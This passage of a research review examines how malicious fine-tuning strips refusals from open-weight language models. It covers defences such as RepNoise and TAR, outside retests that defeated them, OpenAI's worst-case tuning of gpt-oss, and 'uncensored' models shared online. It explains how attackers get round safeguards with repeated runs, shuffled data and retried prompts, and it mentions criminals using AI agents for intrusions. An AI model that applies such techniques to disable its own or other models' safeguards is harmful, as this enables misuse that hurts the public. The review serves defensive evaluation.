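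The other pairs give weaker evidence. In three of them, the newer model refused 13 to 18 points more before any tampering, so part of its apparent resistance reflects its higher starting point. After one kind of tampering, the newer Gemma model refused more than the older one only on requests for malicious code, which came from a collection Young had compiled, and it refused less on the public test sets.

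Chance also has a large effect on the results. Young ran each test on the larger models only once, but repeated all ten tests on the smallest pair. Refusal rates in the second run differed from the first by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25, and one 14-point difference between the generations disappeared. The study also limited the effort spent on each model, so a more persistent attacker could remove more of the refusal behavior than the study did.

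Of the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 complied with 39% of the dangerous biology requests as released, and the later Llama 3.3 with only 18%. After malicious fine-tuning, they complied with 81% and 78%. The later model was clearly safer for ordinary users, but fine-tuning removed nearly all of that advantage.

### Size, text, release date and safety effort

Young points out that the newer models differ from their predecessors in size, architecture, training data and post-training, and were released 9 to 23 months after them. Developers may also have trained later models on the public test questions, which would raise the models' refusal rates on those tests without making the refusals harder to remove.

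Comparing different sizes from one family avoids some of these problems, but the models in some families differ in more than size. The Llama 3 comparison combines models from three releases, and the two 70B models show how much the release can matter. The researchers also had to compress the 405B model and fine-tune it with a slightly different set-up because it was too large for their hardware.

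The amount of pretraining text is just as hard to separate from size. If a developer trains a whole family on the same 15 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model gets about 1,900 tokens per parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model gets about 210. The smaller model's weights might then be more fragile because of long pretraining, as Springer and colleagues argue, rather than small size. If the developer gives larger models more text instead, size and text grow together, and under the elasticity theory any faster loss of safety would be due to the text.

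The amount of safety training may also vary with model size. *Willing but Unable* (2026) asked three sizes of one code model to write programs with a security flaw. On one set of requests, the 3-billion-parameter model refused none, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 73% and the 14-billion-parameter model refused all of them. On a second set, the refusal rates were 7%, 5% and 100%. The study suggests that smaller models may receive less safety training, but notes that results from one model family aren't enough to establish this. The larger model might also have learned more from the same training, or recognized more of the requests as harmful.

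Differences in safety training between models would distort the results on how quickly they lose their refusals. A small model with little safety training has few refusals to lose, so its learned score in the test by Bowen and colleagues would be low even if fine-tuning could remove those refusals very easily. It would also have a narrow safety gap, as the smallest Qwen models do.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to pretrain models of different sizes on the same text, give them the same safety training, tune the attack to each one, and measure refusals separately from answer quality. They would also need a second set of models, all the same size but pretrained on different text. None of these studies controlled the pretraining of its models, and doing so at the largest sizes would be extremely expensive.

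Giving small and large models "the same safety training" could mean two things. If every model trains on the same safety examples, the larger ones may start out refusing more, because they learn more from each example. If every model trains until it refuses equally often, the larger ones may need fewer examples, which could make their refusals more fragile. Researchers would need to run the experiment both ways to find out whether size itself makes a difference.

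## Stress tests of defences against fine-tuning

Newer and larger models lose their refusals about as easily as older and smaller ones, so some researchers have tried to train resistance into models. The defender has to finish before releasing the weights, while the attacker can choose the data, settings and length of training afterwards. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such defences into two groups. Most try to prevent the model from learning harmful behaviour. The rest let it learn, but try to make its general ability collapse in the process.

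### Unlearning and scrambled activations

Unlearning methods try to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject. The developer needs a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of text on what the model should still know. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards random noise while preserving its performance on the retain set.

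RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), does something similar with harmful questions and answers. Its training loss has the form

loss = L_align − β × L_harm + α × purge

L_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. L_harm is the prediction loss on harmful answers, so subtracting it rewards the model for predicting them badly. The purge term shrinks as the activations on harmful text become more like random noise, which is meant to leave little harmful information for fine-tuning to recover.

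Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful inputs are at right angles to those of the original model. Fine-tuning quickly disabled this defence in the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B on harmful data and then tried to jailbreak them. On average, 84.8% of attempts succeeded on the version with circuit breaking and 72.5% on the version with ordinary refusal training.

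Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why a model can do badly on a forbidden subject and still learn it quickly. Let S be the model's score on the subject, g_S the gradient of that score, g_a the gradient of the attacker's training loss and η the size of one training step. After one small step,

change in S ≈ −η × (g_S · g_a)

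The current value of S does not appear in this expression. Unlearning lowers S but does not specifically alter the gradients, which determine how fast S can rise again.

They tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, using facts it had never seen about 20 fictitious authors. They applied RMU and another unlearning method, NPO, using some of the facts, then fine-tuned the models on other facts about the same authors. A measure of how much of the text the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO. Both final scores were lower than that of the model without unlearning, so the methods slowed the learning but didn't prevent it.

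### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' own defence, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary version of the model for 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights to make it survive better. Writing θ for those weights, TAR minimizes

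λ₁ × average of T(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

The average runs over the simulated attacks. T is low when the safeguard has survived, R is low when the model has kept its other abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. R is defined as

R(θ) = prediction loss on the retain set + |h(θ) − h(θ₀)|²

where h stands for the activations on the retain set and θ₀ for the weights at the start of this stage.

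Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the outcome of a 64-step attack would take a lot of compute. TAR therefore treats the change Δ that the attack makes to the weights as fixed, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ. The developer computes the gradient of T at θ + Δ and applies it to θ.

An earlier method had used the attacker's loss with the sign reversed as T. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss quickly fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they instead maximized the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set, which spreads the probability over many possible next tokens. With this choice of T, training eventually made the simulated attacks fail from beginning to end.

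"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing gives 25%, and on the unrelated subjects in MMLU. In the RMU and TAR columns, cells with two numbers give the accuracy before the attacks, then the average after them.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU | TAR | Unrelated subjects, undefended | Unrelated subjects, TAR |
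|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

RMU lost most of its effect under attack, while TAR kept nearly all of it but lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points. TAR's average of 35.2% for biology could still hide successful attacks, since it would be about the same if four of the 26 attacks had restored all the knowledge and the other 22 had restored none. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied under LoRA and similar methods and under some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

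A version of TAR for refusals was less effective. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the defence lowered the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Booster simulates only one harmful training step, which takes the weights from θ to θ′, and adds a penalty proportional to

L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)

This is how much the model learned from the harmful step. Training the model to bring this amount towards zero should make harmful data less effective, at least close to the released weights.

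### Models designed to break

SEAM, SDD and CTRAP belong to the second group, which tries to ruin the model for anyone who trains it on harmful data. The principle behind SEAM follows from the gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_c the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the first loss, the second changes by about

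−η × (g_h · g_c)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the loss on harmful answers and the loss on ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Each step towards harmful answers then raises the loss on ordinary tasks. However, this is only reliable for small steps, and the gradients may stop opposing each other once the weights have moved some distance.

SDD has the same goal and works through its training data, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests fluently but about something else. A question about breaking into an email account might get advice on growing tomatoes. Training the model to give the harmful answer should then disrupt its general ability to follow instructions. In CTRAP, the developer simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

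### The first outside retests

The earliest thorough retest dates from 2024 and covers RepNoise and TAR. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the defended models that the developers had released, using only the kinds of attack that the defences were meant to withstand.

Rosati and colleagues reported that a Llama 2 7B model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same code and data but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most harmful of the five results was almost as harmful as the result for the undefended model. The attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original code with a standard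 training library.

The same thing happened with TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original biology attacks. Two had reportedly failed, and the third had raised accuracy to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each reached over 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

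Repeated runs favour the attacker, who needs only one success. If an attack works with probability q on each run, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, so a defence that stops most attempts can still give little protection against someone who tries repeatedly.

Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR sometimes worked. In the attacks it resisted, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps, probably because very large updates damaged the model. A small change to the training schedule avoided the spike, and the loss then fell smoothly. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy objective to avoid a defence that works only at the start of an attack, but in these runs TAR's resistance still seems to have depended on the first few steps.

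The defences also had not removed the information. Fine-tuning a TAR model on the retain set, which contains only material that TAR is supposed to leave alone, restored much of the biology knowledge. Training on unrelated text should not restore knowledge that a model has lost. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's compliance with harmful questions.

One TAR model still had access to the knowledge before the attack. It scored about as well as guessing in the original test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, but its accuracy was above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full written answers. A second version of the model fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

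### TamperBench's tests of defences

Hossain and colleagues attacked five defended Llama models, and most of the defences made little difference. The model defended with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, to about 0.76. However, the defended model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight points of that 27-point drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Some of the reduction in harmfulness may come from this lost ability rather than from more refusals.

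TamperBench limits how much accuracy an attack may remove, measured from the defended model's accuracy before the attack. This separates the effect of the attack from that of the defence, but the harmfulness score then leaves out any accuracy lost to the defence itself. A developer who cares about usefulness has to look at both the harmfulness score and that loss.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and to Qwen3-8B, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two post-trained models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the post-trained Llama model and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is worse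 than guessing, yet the models' average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

The recommended settings may not suit every model, and the developers of several defences assumed weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned Booster and a version of TAR against it, then searched again for the most damaging attack on each defended model.

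| Defence and model | Harmfulness under the weaker attack |
|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 reduced to 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama 3 8B base | 0.56 reduced to 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama 3 8B post-trained | 0.39 reduced to 0.22 |

Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is a success. Tuning also reduced the capability loss from the defences in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered the post-trained Llama model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 14 points before tuning and 8 points after. But under the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

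The weaker attack's limits on data and training length are realistic for hosted fine-tuning, but not for someone who has the weights. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in defences that train a model to withstand small disturbances. These defences help less as the share of harmful data rises, and the survey suggests that defences applied before release may share such limits.

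### Longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the limits follow from how developers build the defences. Some protect the model against disturbances up to a certain size, as in

loss = max L_align(θ + δ) + λ × L_c(θ), over all δ in an allowed set

where δ is a disturbance and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. RepNoise protects the activations the model has at release, TAR protects it against short simulated attacks, and SEAM relies on a link between harmful and ordinary training. An attacker who keeps training can move the model beyond the conditions its developer prepared for.

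To test this, the researchers applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples. The defences were Booster, CTRAP, SDD, an unlearning method designed to tolerate small weight changes, and two methods called Vaccine and VAA, which train a model to stay safe under small disturbances. Each attack made three passes over the data, totalling 3,375 steps, and was run at three learning rates. The researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during fine-tuning.

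In all 72 runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so this alone does not show that every defence failed. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, however, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, just as it did without a defence.

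The attack did not always reduce the model's general ability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on general tests rose from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse, but the harmfulness score of Zephyr 7B with this defence rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and its general score fell by only 0.073.

VAA was the most effective defence. On Zephyr 7B, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 in all three attacks. But the defended model started with a general score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, and ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as the general score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The attacker got a somewhat harmful model with little general ability, which counts as a partial success for the defence.

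Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. They also used a single collection of harmful examples, and may not have made the undefended models as harmful as an attacker could. These limitations make it hard to rank the defences, but they don't weaken the main finding much, because a more varied or better-tuned attack would probably do more damage.

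These results fit a wider pattern of developers claiming more resistance than outside testers have confirmed. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred training steps. The units make the gap look larger than it is, since one step usually covers several examples. Zloczower and colleagues used eight examples per step, at which rate 10,000 examples amount to 1,250 steps. This caveat doesn't apply to the original claim for TAR or to the longer resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported for data filtering, since both were given in steps.

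### New proposals in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 try to fix specific weaknesses in the earlier defences. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, address the cost and narrowness of TAR's simulated attacks. They express the problem as finding weights θ that solve

min over θ of [max over attacks A of L_harm(A(θ))], with L_cap(θ) ≤ ε

Here L_harm increases as the attacked model more strongly prefers harmful answers to safe ones. The condition keeps L_cap, the unattacked model's loss on general tasks, below a limit ε. Finding the worst attack at each step would require a full fine-tuning run. AntiDote instead uses a second network that reads the model's activations and generates a set of harmful LoRA weights. Training alternates between the two networks, so the simulated attacks change as the model improves.

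Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They report that it was up to 27.4% more robust than other defences and reduced general ability by less than 0.5%. However, their 52 attacks include jailbreak prompts and changes to activations as well as to weights, so the robustness figure does not measure resistance to fine-tuning alone.

In *SGT*, Shin, Wu and colleagues (2026) find a trigger that makes a model respond safely, then train the model so that its internal features resemble those the trigger produces. They report that an attacker needs much more data to undo this training.

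Li and colleagues try to block the gradients that ordinary unlearning leaves intact. They briefly train a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find the units that respond most. In the real model, they push the inputs to those units far below zero, where the activation function is nearly flat and passes on almost no gradient. When they tested the idea by directly blocking the entire training signal in the most responsive 10% of units, learning of the forbidden facts fell by about 24%, so most of the learning happened without those units. Li and colleagues report that their full method resists fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods.

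CTRAP, another defence published in 2026, was one of the six that Zloczower and colleagues tested, and it did not withstand their tests. Neither they nor Hossain and colleagues tested SEAM, AntiDote, SGT or gradient sealing. So far, the evidence that these four defences resist malicious fine-tuning comes from their developers, as it once did for RepNoise and TAR.

Simpler tampering that requires no training can also defeat some defences against fine-tuning, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found for a Llama model designed to self-destruct.

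### What a fair test requires

A defended model has to be compared with an undefended one under the same attack, and the attack has to continue until it succeeds or makes the model useless. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from research on image classifiers and other earlier systems that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. A curve of harmfulness against training steps is therefore much more informative than one score at the end of a short attack.

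The most harmful result matters more than the average across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the original biology tests of TAR, 20 used the same data and the same basic method with different settings. Qi and colleagues point out that the average over such similar attacks is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could achieve. Testers should search over settings, repeat each attack with different random seeds and use more than one implementation. They should also vary the wording and format of the test questions, because a model that fails a multiple-choice test may still write out the correct answer.

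Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could make any model tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise. Testers should therefore also measure how much general ability a defence removes, by comparing the defended model with the original on a broad set of tasks, including harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. A developer willing to accept a drop from 0.45 to 0.18 on MMLU-Pro could release a weaker model instead, so a defence that causes such a drop should at least do better than that alternative.

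No finite set of tests covers everything an attacker might do, so a claim that a model resists fine-tuning should specify the data, methods and amount of training it covers. Qi and colleagues compare this with burglary ratings for safes, such as TL-15, which means that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

Testers also need a way to measure the attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues mention steps, tokens, computing power and human effort as possible units, but there is no agreed standard. Exhaustive testing requires too many resources, and researchers don't yet know which attacks a good test must include.

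### Whether a higher cost is worth having

*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tamper resistance is largely a matter of raising the attacker's costs, particularly if the attacker has an AI model to help with the engineering. By this standard, defences can be useful even if none is permanent. But the starting cost is very low. *Badllama 3* put the cost of removing Llama 3 8B's refusals at under $0.50, so a defence that made the attack take 100 times as long would raise it to at most about $50. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

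An attacker has to overcome the defence only once, because others can download the modified weights, whereas any loss of ability caused by the defence affects every legitimate user. Making the attack harder helps more if the attacker then needs something that money can't easily buy, such as specialist data that few people have.

The case for these defences is stronger when the person training the model isn't a determined attacker with the weights. CRL reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning, and Booster worked well on one model when harmful examples were scarce and training was short. A provider of hosted fine-tuning, which can also screen the data and test the result, could use either. A company adapting a model in good faith benefits too, provided the defence doesn't make the model much worse at its job. But none of these defences is reason enough to release the weights of a model that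 its developer thinks would be too dangerous without its safeguards.

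## Modified models: worst-case tests and actual use

Defences against fine-tuning rarely survive a determined attacker, so a developer that publishes model weights has to assume someone will remove the model's refusals. The decision to publish then depends on what the model could do without them and how much that adds to what attackers can already get. OpenAI tried to measure both before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025.

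### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker could make it. The OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

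The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained two specialised versions, one on biology tasks with access to a web browser and the other on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

The biology results show why it matters which version a developer tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert level of roughly 20%. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version scored below the expert level of 54%, even after training aimed at that skill. Most of its overall gain came from removing refusals and adding a web browser.

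The researchers compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
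| Written questions about threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Fine-tuning barely improved performance in computer security. The specialised version did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from difficulty working independently, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach.

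OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and their findings contributed to the decision to go ahead. In the conference version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues (2026) write that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

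The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. A better-equipped attacker might therefore get more out of the model. But the filtering may not have mattered much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction.

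The comparison also has a weakness in the opposite direction, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. Experts wrote the questions on unpublished protocols from their own laboratory work so that no model could have seen the answers online. Both the released gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version beat the other open-weight models on these questions, which is harder to reconcile with a claim of minimal added risk.

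### How the comparison has aged

The comparison covers the open-weight models of August 2025, and newer ones are much better at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it performed like one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulated networks had no active defenders and differ from the ones OpenAI used, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

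Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai achieved the improvement entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, without new pretraining.

That undermines one of the more reassuring gpt-oss results, that fine-tuning hardly improved a model's hacking ability. Z.ai trained on a far larger and more varied set of tasks than Wallace and colleagues did. Most criminal groups couldn't match that effort, but a company or a state could, and everyone else can now use the weights of GLM-5.3.

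Outside tests show that GLM-5.3 is a strong model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations five months earlier because of its hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

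However, a model with strong general ability is not necessarily good at hacking. The British institute and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open-weight model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, in all 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 tasks on average.

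### Tests of released and modified versions

Developers' testing was uneven before 2026. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models that year without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Z.ai's releases show how little a developer may report. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that Z.ai published no results for the model on safeguards or hacking benchmarks. Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls and giving selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also published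 the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this process and mentions no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version.

Government testers have also concentrated on the released versions.

| Tester | Model | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Released version, and versions fine-tuned to comply and to do harm |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Released version, with and without jailbreak prompts |
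| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Released versions, with repeated attempts at refused tasks |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Released version, and a version with its restrictions removed |

CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic that went further. It reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but one would expect high rates given the fine-tuning research.

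None of these 2026 tests repeated the most demanding part of OpenAI's, which was training the model to be more capable of harm. They therefore measure the abilities the developer gave the model and can miss any that an attacker might add.

### Modified models in circulation

People who want a model without refusals rarely need to fine-tune one themselves. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, had labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A year earlier, the site had more than 200,000 text-generation models in total, according to Özcan and colleagues.

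The count is a rough estimate of how many modified models are available. It relies on labels that uploaders choose, so it misses unlabelled models and includes labelled ones whose safeguards still partly work. One uploader of a modified GLM-5.3 claims the model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Several entries may also be copies of the same model in different formats.

Demand for modified models is harder to measure. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, but that figure is for OpenAI's original version. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one company may download a model many times and one person may share a copy with thousands.

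People and companies publish "uncensored" models for several different reasons. Wallace and colleagues cite a version of DeepSeek R1 from the search company Perplexity, meant to answer questions that Chinese censorship had ruled out. Other uploaders advertise their models for attacking computer systems. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, and in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site, and the company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

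Security experts disagree about how much this matters. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter. A developer who distributes software for removing safeguards replied that the result is only a model that answers questions. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal directions helped make safeguards easy to remove, said he felt "a bit torn".

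### Crimes and attacks

The clearest documented harm involves image models. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The modifications matter here because people have fine-tuned and shared models specifically for this purpose. The model's output is itself illegal, so the offender needs no further skill or equipment to commit the crime.

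For language models, it is less clear that removing safeguards matters, particularly in hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. AISI's testers likewise found that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but trying again was enough to get past the refusal. An attacker who describes the work as ordinary security research can therefore use the released model. The safeguards mattered much more in OpenAI's written questions about biological threats, where the released model answered none.

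Attackers have also misused closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points to Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who used AI agents to carry out much of an intrusion. They used Claude, a closed model, through Anthropic's own service, so Anthropic could see what they were doing and report on it. That would have been impossible if they had run GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Saxe expects privately run models to let many more groups work this way.

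In another case, Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as evidence that developers can't enforce such terms once the weights are public. This use may not have involved removing the models' refusals.

Serious attacks are difficult to connect to a particular open-weight model. Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Lambert considers this an argument against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied rapid and visible damage. But a month is a short time to plan, discover and investigate an attack. A model running on an attacker's own machine also leaves no record with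 its developer, so investigators may find the malicious code without learning which model wrote it.

Price could matter more to criminals than refusals do. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's low price worries security researchers because cheap models make it easier to automate attacks.

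### Whether one more release matters

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available. This is a sensible way to assess a single release decision. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives the public of its benefits.

The difficulty comes from applying the test repeatedly. Suppose every developer approves a release that raises the capability of the best open-weight model by no more than δ. If that capability starts at C₀, then after n releases it can be as high as

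C₀ + n × δ

which has no upper limit. In invented units, let the best open model start at 60, let serious danger begin at 100, and let each release add 4. Every release looks minor compared with the one before it, and the tenth reaches 100. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by testing it against the "High" level. A developer that makes only the marginal comparison has no point at which to stop.

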